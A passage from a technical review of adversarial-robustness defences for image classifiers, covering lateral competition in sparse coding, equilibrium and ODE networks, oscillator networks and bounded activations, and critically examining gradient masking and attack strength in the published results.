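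Competition bends the surface because a perturbation at right angles to one unit's pattern usually overlaps with another's. In the example, adding (0, 0.5) changes the input to (1, 0.5). A's match is still 1, so without competition its output would stay at 0.9. But B's match rises from 0.6 to 1, and the two units inhibit each other until both settle at 0.5625. To bring A back to 0.9, the input's first number would have to rise from 1 to about 1.34. A's iso-response surface therefore curves away from the origin, and A responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its pattern.

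The bend also changes the direction of an attack. A gradient attack on one unit moves at right angles to its iso-response surface. For an ordinary unit, that direction is always parallel to the weights. For unit A at (1, 0.5), the response rises fastest in the direction (0.8, −0.6), which removes the part of the input that excites B. Once B's response reaches zero, the attack continues along A's own pattern. Paiton and colleagues infer that an attacker has to make the picture look more like the patterns in the dictionary, which should make the perturbation more meaningful to people.

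However, this does not mean that the attacker needs a larger perturbation, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly address perturbation size. In the example, the attacker needs a smaller one, because competition makes A more sensitive to small changes in some directions as well as more selective. Starting from (1, 0.5), a perturbation of length 0.27 raises A from 0.5625 to 0.9, while an ordinary unit would need a perturbation of length 0.34 for the same increase. An attacker who wants to silence A has the same advantage, because exciting B helps to suppress A.

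### Attacks on small networks

Paiton and colleagues first measured the curvature in layers trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural photographs. The layers had two, four or ten times as many units as pixels. For 100 units in each layer, they examined 600 two-dimensional slices through the space of possible patches. The surfaces curved away from the origin in nearly all the slices, and the curvature increased with the number of units. These units responded strongly to fewer natural patches than linear units with the same weights did, so competition made them more selective.

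They then attacked classifiers for MNIST handwritten digits and for greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels. Some networks had an LCA layer, trained without labels, followed by one or two ordinary layers trained to classify its activities. The control networks had the same number of trainable weights as the LCA networks and used leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs where ReLU has zero slope. The first layers had 768 or 1,568 units for MNIST and 1,568 or 3,136 for CIFAR-10.

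The attack followed the gradient towards a randomly chosen wrong label in steps of 0.005, with no limit except the valid pixel range. It stopped when the network assigned 90% confidence to that label. Since a network can be overconfident, the researchers rescaled the logits before the attack so that confidence matched accuracy about equally well in each pair of networks. They recorded the mean squared distance between the original and perturbed versions of all 10,000 test images.

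The average distance was larger with the LCA layer in all but one comparison. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller with two ordinary layers after the LCA layer than with one. Paiton and colleagues show the distances in box plots and do not give robust accuracy at any fixed perturbation size, so their results are hard to compare with those of other defences. A picture can also cross the class boundary long before the network reaches 90% confidence in the new label.

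On MNIST, the perturbed digits often resembled the target. For example, one attack turned a 1 into something that looked like a 3. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had no recognisable meaning. All the networks had clean accuracy between 98.0% and 98.8% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, networks with the LCA layer had clean accuracy of 56% to 69%, which was one to five percentage points lower than without it.

Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the MNIST result. The attack always reached its confidence target, usually well before the 500-step limit, and the Carlini and Wagner attack gave similar results on the smallest pair of MNIST networks. But the two groups of networks differed in more than competition. The LCA layer learned to reconstruct images, while the control's first layer learned to classify them and was trained with dropout. A feedforward layer with the same dictionary would have been a better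 control, but Paiton and colleagues used one to measure selectivity and not in the attacks.

### A retina and cortex in front of a classifier

*Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (Kim, Rego and colleagues, 2020) tested a more elaborate design on ImageNet. A model of the retina, with lateral inhibition between its cells, converts the image into noisy electrical spikes. The spike counts over 128 milliseconds then weight the original pixels, and several LCA layers encode and reconstruct the result. Higher layers can inhibit activity in lower layers that conflicts with their own, or excite activity that agrees with it.

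Kim and colleagues perturbed 1,000 validation pictures with PGD, then cleaned them with their model and several other methods. They did not state the perturbation budget. The attacker could see only the ResNet50 classifier, not the retina or the sparse-coding layers in front of it.

| Processing before classification | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
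| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 45.9% | 23.5% |
| Total variation minimisation | 40.8% | 25.3% |
| Retina model | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina, sparse coding and top-down feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% |

Most of the gain came from the retina model. Sparse coding added about five points on attacked pictures, and top-down feedback added 0.3, or three pictures out of 1,000. Kim and colleagues say that feedback had no significant quantitative effect on ImageNet. In a small MNIST model, feedback pulled ambiguous digits towards typical ones, but the researchers could also make the model "hallucinate" a 5 or an 8 by activating the corresponding units in the upper layer. An attacker who reached that layer could presumably use the feedback in the same way.

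The paper calls the output of its model "inherently immune to adversarial examples". This claim is far too strong, since the attack used no information about the defence and still lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 35.7%. An adaptive attack would have to average over the retina's noise and either backpropagate through the sparse-coding layers or approximate their gradients with BPDA.

### A certificate for small perturbations

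A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it proves that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the answer. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derived one for a single sparse-coding layer followed by a linear classifier. Their activities may be negative, but the objective is the same. The answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most ν, provided that

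ν ≤ min{ τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c }.

Here ρ is the margin between the top two scores, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The constant ηₛ, which must be below 1, measures how far any group of s patterns is from being orthogonal. The encoder gap τₛ measures how far all but s of the units are from becoming active. A silent unit's pattern matches the reconstruction error with a strength of at most λ, and the unit's distance from becoming active is λ minus that strength.

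In the two-unit example with the input (1, 0), the reconstruction error is (0.1, 0), which matches B's pattern with a strength of 0.06. The gap with s = 1 is therefore 0.04, so the certificate can cover perturbations of length 0.02 at most. The certificate is fairly conservative here, because B becomes active only when a perturbation is longer than 0.05.

The theorem requires patterns of length 1, a positive encoder gap for the picture and an exact minimum of the sparse-coding objective. A network that stops settling early computes only an approximation, which the theorem does not cover. ηₛ is impractical to compute for a large dictionary, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with a more pessimistic bound based on the overlaps between patterns. They warn that this condition may become prohibitive for convolutional dictionaries, whose patterns are shifted copies of one another.

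The gap cannot exceed λ, so the certified length cannot exceed λ/2. Sulam and colleagues trained models with 256 patterns on MNIST, using λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits the certificates to lengths of 0.1 and 0.15. Their theory assumes that pictures have a length of at most 1. On 200 test digits, the share of answers that were both correct and certified was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each picture and gives the most common answer. A larger λ raises the limit but makes the description of each picture cruder, which can reduce accuracy.

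### Attacks through the settling process

The results are much less encouraging with larger networks and attackers who know the defence. *LCANets* (2022) put convolutional LCA layers in front of ordinary networks and attacked the combined networks with full knowledge of those layers. It concluded that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse-coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks". According to Teti's talk on *LCANets*, the networks were competitive under a query-based attack on UCF-101, a dataset of human action videos, but not robust under white-box PGD on the same videos.

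Teti also says that attackers in earlier work knew little or nothing about the sparse-coding layer. That is true of the attacks by Kim and colleagues, but Paiton and colleagues attacked the complete network. The result from Paiton and colleagues is compatible with the one from *LCANets*, since a network can require larger perturbations than its control and still fail well within the usual perturbation budgets.

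Results from another defence also suggest that robustness on small pictures may not carry over to ImageNet. *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2018) tests a defence that reconstructs the picture before classifying it. The paper reports that this method beat other defences under BPDA on CIFAR-10 but was "extremely susceptible" to white-box attacks on ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 62.5% under a one-step attack on the reconstructed picture to 25.2% under one on the sparse activities, although the second attack had half the stated ℓ2 size. Like predictive feedback, the defence cannot remove a perturbation that its own patterns can produce.

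*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports a more optimistic result for a frontend that keeps only the largest activities and rounds each to plus or minus 1. According to the paper, a network with this frontend, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, can approach the robustness of adversarial training under white-box attacks at 8/255, where an undefended network scores 0%. But rounding can mask gradients, so the result depends on how well the attack approximated the rounding.

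*Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) tested adversarial attacks on ISTA, a standard iterative method for solving sparse-coding problems, and LISTA, which runs a fixed number of steps with trained weights. LISTA was more sensitive to the attacks, so training the settling process to be fast may make it more fragile. Adversarial training made LISTA much more robust, with slightly larger errors on clean inputs. These experiments measured errors in the recovered signal, not in classification, and a classifier can turn a small recovery error into a wrong label.

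More recent proposals leave the question of worst-case attacks open. In *WARP-LCA*, Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2025) call convolutional LCA "highly effective" for robust image recognition, which fits the results on noise and other corruptions better than the white-box results. *ConwayNet* (2026) tested a different form of lateral inhibition, inspired by the cellular automaton Game of Life. The inhibition raised accuracy under noise by more than ten percentage points in a shallow convolutional network, but by less in a wide ResNet, where it acted on learned features instead of the input image. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels changed 17.0% of previously correct answers with inhibition and 21.3% without it.

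Competition may be more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it. *LCANets* reports that an LCA layer significantly increased the robustness of adversarially trained networks to both corruptions and attacks, and Teti's talk shows this comparison on CIFAR-10. Testing the gain fairly would require an attack adapted to the settling process, because MeanSparse also appeared to improve adversarially trained networks until a stronger attack removed the benefit.

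## Recurrent networks that settle into a stable state

Sparse-coding layers and the original form of predictive feedback both run until their activities stop changing. Some designers define the whole network by its stable state, hoping that a network that returns to the same state after its activities are disturbed will also give the same answer after a small change to the image. However, perturbing the image moves the stable state itself, as it does in predictive coding.

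### How far the resting state can move

A recurrent network with activity z and input image x replaces z with f(z, x) at each step. It has settled when it reaches a fixed point, z* = f(z*, x). Suppose that, for a fixed image, changing z changes f(z, x) by at most a times as much, where a < 1. If two copies of the network are given the same image but start in different states, the distance between their states shrinks to at most a times its previous value at each step, so they converge to the same state.

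Now let an attacker change the picture to x′, which moves the resting state to z′. If changing the picture while holding z fixed changes f by at most b times as much, then

‖z* − z′‖ = ‖f(z*, x) − f(z′, x′)‖ ≤ a‖z* − z′‖ + b‖x − x′‖,

and rearranging gives

‖z* − z′‖ ≤ b/(1 − a) · ‖x − x′‖.

With b = 1, the settled state moves by at most 2 times the change in the picture if a = 0.5, and by at most 10 times if a = 0.9. The network z ← az + x reaches this limit because it settles at x/(1 − a). With a = 0.9, its settled state doesn't depend on its starting state, but it multiplies every perturbation by ten, because the perturbation enters again at each step while nine-tenths of its earlier effect remains.

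For the predictive coding unit in the earlier two-input example, a and b are both 0.5, so the bound is 1, which matches the Lipschitz constant of its settled response.

A designer can make the bound as small as they like by reducing b, but this also weakens the response to real differences between cats and dogs, which shrinks the margin.

### Deep equilibrium networks

Deep equilibrium networks, which Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019, apply this idea at large scale. They use a single layer that receives its own output along with the picture, and a numerical solver searches directly for the fixed point. If repeating the layer converges, the result is equivalent to an infinitely deep network with the same weights in every layer.

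Training and attacking such a network both require gradients at the equilibrium. Let J hold the derivatives of f with respect to z, and B its derivatives with respect to x. Differentiating z* = f(z*, x) gives dz* = J dz* + B dx, so

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹B,

where I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − J)⁻¹ corresponds to 1/(1 − a) in the bound. Software avoids inverting the matrix by solving a second fixed-point problem, and it does not need to store the steps that led to the equilibrium. However, the formula is correct only if the solver has actually found a fixed point. A general deep equilibrium network does not guarantee that one exists. "Monotone" versions do, and some come with robustness certificates, but they restrict the layer's weights and the certificates do not scale well.

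*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that deep equilibrium networks did not resist small perturbations in experiments, although researchers had expected them to because a fixed point can attract nearby states. Yang, Pang and Liu trained one of these networks on clean CIFAR-10 images in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023). Its accuracy was 92.53% on clean images and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack.

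Yang and colleagues then used adversarial training, which made the gradients much less reliable. In one network, the solver took eight steps and did not converge. Applying f once more still changed the state by over 75% of its size. PGD with the equilibrium formula left accuracy at 79.97%, slightly higher than the clean accuracy of 78.24%. When they calculated the gradient by unrolling a few steps instead, accuracy fell to 37.07%. Square, the query-based attack in AutoAttack, reduced it to 5.95% without using gradients.

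Part of the problem remains even when the solver converges, because a defender can read the answer from one of the solver's earlier states, which the equilibrium formula ignores. For a network trained with 50 solver steps, reading an earlier state raised accuracy under one attack on the final state from 37.77% to 75.25%. Yang and colleagues then estimated gradients at the intermediate states, and an attack that used those gradients reduced accuracy to 12.44%.

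The paper's best defence averaged the states from all the solver's steps. The table compares it with ordinary networks of the same size. All the networks were adversarially trained and attacked at 8/255.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium network, large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
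| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Equilibrium network, extra large | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Under AutoAttack, the larger equilibrium network scored about two points higher than its counterpart. But ten-step PGD, normally the weaker attack, lowered the scores of both equilibrium networks more than AutoAttack did. If we use the lower of the two scores for every network, the equilibrium networks score slightly lower than their counterparts at both sizes. Most of their robustness therefore seems to come from adversarial training, and little or none from the fixed point.

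A later paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), argues that adversarial training leaves the intermediate states poorly controlled. Its method includes random intermediate states in the training loss and updates the input between solver steps to make the predictions less uncertain. The paper reports better robustness than strong conventional networks. The input updates add another computation for an attack to differentiate through, so this comparison depends heavily on how well the attack handled them.

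### Neural differential equations

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces a sequence of layers with activity z that changes continuously over time according to dz/dt = f(z, t). A numerical solver calculates z at time T. The picture usually determines only the starting state. If every starting state led to the same equilibrium, a network that ran long enough would give every picture the same answer. A classifier that relies on settling therefore needs several equilibria, each reached from its own region of starting states.

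Stability ensures that sufficiently small perturbations die out, but the region in which this happens may be smaller than the perturbations an attacker can make. For example, the equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at z = 1, which we can label "cat", and z = −1, "dog", with the boundary between their regions at 0. If a picture starts the network at z = 0.1, the network reaches 0.998 after five units of time. If an attacker lowers the starting state to −0.1, the network reaches −0.998 instead, so a difference of 0.2 has grown to almost 2.

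The same equation can also mislead an attack. Close to z = 1, the effect of a small change in the starting state shrinks as e^(−2t), to less than 0.005% of its original size after five units of time. The solver's approximation errors can easily be larger than that. According to Yang, Pang and Liu, solvers that choose their own step size tolerate enough error to allow gradient masking in adversarially trained neural ODEs. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) raises the same concern.

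*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents SODEF, a defence that places a neural ODE between a feature extractor and the final classification layers. Training pushes the extracted features towards Lyapunov-stable equilibria, meaning that a state starting close enough to one stays close to it. The feature extractor can itself be adversarially trained. With an extractor trained by TRADES, SODEF's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 57.76%, compared with 53.69% for the original TRADES classifier.

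Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found a flaw in the original evaluation of SODEF. That evaluation ran AutoAttack on SODEF directly and also tested SODEF on pictures that AutoAttack had made against the TRADES classifier. But AutoAttack returns the unperturbed picture if it fails or if the classifier was already wrong, so most of the transferred pictures were clean. AutoAttack also doesn't push a picture further into the wrong class once it has crossed the boundary, which makes the successful examples less likely to transfer.

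Croce and colleagues ran 100 steps of a version of PGD on the TRADES classifier, with three different losses, and transferred all the resulting images to SODEF. SODEF's accuracy on 1,000 images was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for TRADES alone under AutoAttack. The difference is small, but the attack used no gradients from the differential equation.

SODEF's developers calculated gradients with the adjoint method, which solves another differential equation instead of differentiating the steps the solver took. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, backpropagated through those steps directly. This stronger attack reduced robust accuracy to 49.28%, more than four points below that of the same adversarially trained classifier without the neural ODE.

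SODEF was one of nine defences in the study by Croce and colleagues, all of which ran some iterative computation while classifying. The robust accuracy of all nine was lower than the original papers had reported, and four weakened the networks they were supposed to protect. Another of the nine resembles predictive coding in that it adjusts the activity in each layer to reduce a reconstruction error. Its reported robust accuracy at a budget of only 2/255 was 34.5%, but the new attack reduced this to 5.6%. The unprotected network scored 0%, but the defence needs 59 times as much computing time per picture.

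### Oscillators in place of ordinary units

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary units with oscillators that influence one another. Their networks, known as AKOrN, build on the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to study how oscillators fall into step. In its original form, each oscillator i has an angle θᵢ that changes according to

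dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

The constant ωᵢ is the speed at which the oscillator would rotate by itself. A positive connection Jᵢⱼ pulls oscillator i towards the angle of oscillator j, and a negative one pushes it towards the opposite angle.

In AKOrN, each oscillator is an arrow xᵢ of length 1 in N dimensions. When N = 2, it points to a position on a circle. The arrows may start in random directions, and a layer then repeats the following steps.

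1. For each arrow, it adds a pull cᵢ, which comes from the picture or the previous layer, to the weighted directions of the connected arrows. This gives the total pull yᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ.
2. It removes the part of yᵢ that points along the arrow itself, which leaves only the part at right angles. This is the projection step.
3. It adds a learned rotation, which corresponds to ωᵢ.
4. It moves the arrow by γ times the result, where γ is a learned step size, and rescales it to length 1.

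After the last step, the layer forms weighted sums of the arrows and measures their lengths. These lengths reflect how the arrows point relative to one another, because arrows that point in different directions partly cancel. The lengths then determine the pulls in the next layer. After three such layers, the network averages the features over the picture and assigns a class.

This system has an energy,

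E = −½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢᵀJᵢⱼxⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢᵀxᵢ,

which never rises in continuous time if the connections are symmetric and the rotations meet certain conditions. Miyato and colleagues did not impose those conditions on the networks they trained, because asymmetric connections performed better. Their convolutional network for CIFAR-10 also runs for only three steps per layer. It therefore has no guarantee of settling, and the b/(1 − a) bound does not apply to it.

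The oscillator networks were trained on clean pictures with ordinary augmentations, then attacked with a version of AutoAttack that averages over the random starting directions. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the convolutional version had a robust accuracy of 58.91% and a clean accuracy of 88.91%. A variant that also used attention, which lets distant parts of the picture interact, had a robust accuracy of 51.56%. A network that repeated ordinary convolutions instead of oscillator updates had a robust accuracy of 0%, so recurrence alone does not explain the result. However, the attention variant's robust accuracy also fell to 0.00% with N = 4.

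Removing the projection from the update rule has an even more puzzling effect, since it only changes how far each arrow turns. An AKOrN network's accuracy on adversarial examples was 64.9% with the projection and 0.1% without it, although removing it raised clean accuracy by about five points.

Overshooting is one possible explanation. With N = 2, γ = 1 and no rotation, a pull of length 1 at 60° to an arrow turns the arrow by 41° with projection and by 30° without it. A pull ten times as long turns the arrow by 55° without projection, just short of the pull's direction. With projection, the arrow turns by 83°, past the pull, then swings back by 76° and keeps jumping from side to side without settling. Strong pulls would thus produce erratic activity only with projection. Miyato and colleagues show noisy oscillators in their networks with N = 2. Such activity might make a network insensitive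 to small perturbations, but it might also make the gradient unreliable for finding them.

Miyato and colleagues also compared AKOrN with ResNets trained on images with Gaussian noise. These reached robust accuracies of only 22.3% and 25.5%, so noise tolerance alone does not explain AKOrN's score. They also report that the perturbations that fool AKOrN at the very large budget of 64/255 are interpretable, which is some evidence that its gradients carry useful information.

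### Oscillatory predictive learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) combined AKOrN with X-PhiNet, a form of predictive pretraining that needs no labels. X-PhiNet makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and passes both through the same AKOrN encoder, which describes each as a vector. A small predictor network then predicts one version's vector from the other's. The closer the prediction is in direction to the actual vector, the lower the training loss. A second predictor takes the first one's output and predicts the vector for the unaltered picture, with squared error as the loss.

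The researchers also maintain a slow copy of the encoder, whose weights become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the main encoder's after each update. After 400 passes through the training pictures, they keep the slow copy, discard the predictors and add a classification layer. They then train the network on labelled pictures for another 400 passes. Neither stage uses adversarial examples. The finished classifier does not make predictions about its own lower layers, so the method is predictive in a different sense from predictive coding.

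The table shows how the two ingredients performed on CIFAR-10, separately and together. The attack was the "rand" version of AutoAttack, which is meant for randomised models. It used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and averaged gradients over 20 draws.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
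| Oscillators alone | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The final score is the average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. If it were accurate, the network would be more robust than the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, with about 1/358 of the training computation. On CIFAR-100, the network scored 50.44%, which is also far above the leader's score.

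Predictive pretraining does not help the ResNet, so any benefit depends on the oscillators. But the last two rows are not a perfectly fair comparison, because pretraining more than tripled the training computation. With 200 passes of pretraining instead of 400, robust accuracy was 69.56%.

The robustness is also remarkably sensitive to the design.

| Oscillator dimension N | Steps per layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
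|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| 2 | 5 | 65.36% | 54.05% |
| 4 | 3 | 92.06% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 5 | 92.10% | 0.02% |

When N = 2, unrolling the network for two extra steps lowers robust accuracy by 22.6 points, mostly because the network makes more mistakes on clean pictures. The extra steps should not do so much damage if the oscillators are approaching a stable state. When N = 4, the extra steps have almost no effect on clean accuracy, which fits the idea that the two-dimensional oscillators overshoot while the four-dimensional ones behave more smoothly.

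Habibi and colleagues conjecture instead that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that individual features cannot follow the perturbation. Four dimensions, they suggest, would let the perturbation grow without disturbing the agreement between oscillators. The collapse is equally compatible with gradient masking, since raising N to 4 may simply have made the gradients useful to the attacker.

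Training is less predictable than the small standard deviation suggests. In separate experiments, two runs with the same listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. The less robust run had the higher clean accuracy, 89.61% against 87.91%. Another network with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%, so a high score does not seem to require the random start.

### Signs of masked gradients in the oscillator results

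Habibi and colleagues tested for gradient masking in several ways. In one test, they increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20, 50 and 100, and accuracy fell from 79.80% to 77.90%, 76.51% and 76.10%. They take the steady decline as a sign that the gradients are informative. The decline shows that more steps make the attack stronger, but accuracy was still falling at 100 steps, and gradients that point only roughly in the right direction would produce a similar curve.

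They also ran Square, which left accuracy at 81.81%. This is higher than the white-box score, so the usual warning sign for masking is absent. However, the test is easy to pass because Square compares the network's scores before and after each change, and random starting directions make that comparison unreliable. The "rand" version of AutoAttack omits Square and contains only two attacks, both of which depend on gradients.

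The transfer test was much less reassuring. Habibi and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with 100 PGD steps and tested the oscillator networks on the resulting images. At the same budget of 8/255, accuracy with predictive pretraining was 70.59%, about six points lower than under the white-box attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 78.52% under the transfer attack and 82.11% under white-box PGD. Since the transfer attack did better without using any information about the oscillator networks, the white-box attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. With the adversarially trained CNN-F, by contrast, a transfer attack was about 17 points weaker than PGD on the first pass.

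The 76.63% figure therefore overstates worst-case robustness. Habibi and colleagues partly concede this by saying that stronger adaptive attacks may lower that figure. Even 70.59% is probably too high, because a ResNet-50 is a poor substitute for a network of oscillators.

The benefit of predictive pretraining may also be smaller than reported. Oscillators alone scored 67.05% on the transferred pictures and 64.98% under the white-box attack. Pretraining thus adds 11.65 points under the white-box attack but only 3.54 under the transfer attack. The gain is 5.61 points if we compare each network's lowest score. Pretraining may have made the network somewhat more robust while making its gradients less useful to an attacker.

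### How the DiffPure comparison fared

Habibi and colleagues compare their result with DiffPure, which they list at 71.29%. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it before classification. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model restores the content using what it has learned about natural pictures. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation without destroying the object in the picture.

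DiffPure's original evaluation combined AutoAttack with the adjoint method. Later researchers found better ways to calculate the gradient through the long denoising process. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the two classifiers most often used with DiffPure.

| Evaluation | Wide ResNet-28-10 | Wide ResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| *DiffAttack* (2023) | 46.88% | 45.31% |
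| Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | – | 45.83% |

The choice of attack mattered as well as the gradient. With Lee and Kim's improved gradients, DiffPure with the smaller classifier scored 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under 200 steps of PGD, with each gradient averaged over 20 draws. They therefore recommend PGD over AutoAttack for diffusion-based defences. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also questions AutoAttack's reliability on these defences, because the "rand" version of AutoAttack is sometimes weaker than the standard one even on randomised defences. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) still uses 200 PGD steps and 20 draws for its adaptive tests, whereas the strongest PGD attack on the oscillators used 100 steps and five draws.

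The other defence in the comparison, Lee and Kim's improved purification method, has the same problem. The oscillator paper lists its accuracy as 70.47%, which was measured under AutoAttack. Under PGD, it was 55.82%. Lee and Kim also found that purification can harm a classifier that is already robust. Adding it to one adversarially trained network reduced accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 58.24%, or to 52.97% with more noise.

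Correcting these figures makes the oscillators' lead look larger, but it also shows how unreliable the evaluation used for both defences is. DiffPure's developers had also argued against gradient masking by showing that accuracy was higher under Square than under AutoAttack, yet the true score turned out to be at least 20 points lower. The oscillator network's score may not fall as far, because the network has only nine update steps and an attacker can backpropagate through all of them exactly. Attacks on DiffPure, by contrast, had to process the denoising chain in segments to fit it into memory, according to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026).

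Exact gradients can still be unhelpful to an attacker if the oscillators behave erratically. A more demanding attack could compute perturbations on the N = 4 version, which has nearly the same architecture and whose gradients clearly work, and transfer them to the N = 2 version. Another could run the projection step normally but skip it when calculating the gradient, as in BPDA. If accuracy stayed close to 70% under both attacks, the evidence for robustness would be much stronger.

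## Bounded and saturating activation functions

The LessWrong commenter who suggested a "less extremizing nonlinearity than ReLU" did not define the phrase. It could mean a function with a bounded output, such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1. It could also mean a function with a smaller slope, so that a unit's output changes less when its summed input changes, or one that makes the whole network less confident about inputs unlike its training data.

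A function can have one of these properties without the others. tanh(10z) stays between −1 and 1, but near zero it rises ten times as steeply as ReLU. Half of ReLU, 0.5·max(z, 0), has a smaller slope but no upper limit, and doubling the next layer's weights cancels the halving. The slope of the activation function is therefore a poor guide to a network's sensitivity unless something also limits the weights. A network with bounded activations can also assign a class an extremely high probability. If 1,000 units have outputs between 0 and 1, and their weights for two classes differ by 0.02 on average, the gap between the two logits can reach 20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999999998.

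### Confidence far from the training data

There is a proof that ReLU networks are extreme in the sense of confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered what happens when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α. They showed that for almost every x there is a class k whose probability approaches certainty:

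exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞,

where fₖ is the logit for class k.

The proof relies on the logits being piecewise linear, with a finite number of linear regions. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line, so it eventually stays in one region. In that region the logit for class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the slopes and aₖ is the constant. The lead of the class with the largest vₖ·x therefore grows linearly with α. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.5α, the leading class has a probability of 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

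The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't help, because they still grow without limit.

Radial basis function networks compare the input with stored points. Each stored point contributes less as the input moves away from it, so all the logits approach zero and every class ends up with the same probability. Tanh units, however, typically settle at −1 or 1 far from the data, so the logits settle at fixed values that may still heavily favour one class. Bounding the output prevents any probability from approaching exactly 1, but it does not make the network uncertain there.

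Hein and colleagues also tested the effect by scaling up images of random noise until ordinarily trained networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, and the theorem does not apply directly to images confined to that range. But after the researchers clipped the values to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

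Hein and colleagues point out that this is a different problem from adversarial examples. The theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the data, while an adversarial example is very close to a real picture. Suppose two classes each consist of a single number, −1 and 1, and a classifier answers with the sign of the input and uses the input itself as the logit gap. Its boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points, so no perturbation smaller than 1 changes the answer, but its confidence still approaches certainty as the input grows. Another classifier could be completely uncertain about distant inputs but have its boundary at 0.99, so that moving the point at 1 by just over 0.01 would cause an error.

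Training can also lower confidence without a new activation function. Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks on both real images and noise images, and penalised the highest confidence they could find within 0.3 of each noise image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced mean confidence on noise images altered to raise confidence from 100% to 11.2%, where the minimum for ten classes is 10%. Confidence on adversarial versions of real test images fell from 100% to 63.3%, although the training had not included any. Lower confidence could help a system reject doubtful images, but the network can still choose the wrong label.

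### Putting a cap on ReLU

The simplest way to bound ReLU is to cut it off at a maximum t. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this bounded ReLU as a defence:

fₜ(z) = 0 if z < 0, z if 0 ≤ z < t, and t if z ≥ t.

They reasoned that a perturbation builds up as it passes through the layers, and that a cap would limit the build-up. For an ordinary ReLU network F, the change in output is at most M‖Δx‖, where Δx is the perturbation and M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For the bounded version they give

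‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖,

where **1** is a vector of ones. This limit does not depend on the weights, which they present as an advantage.

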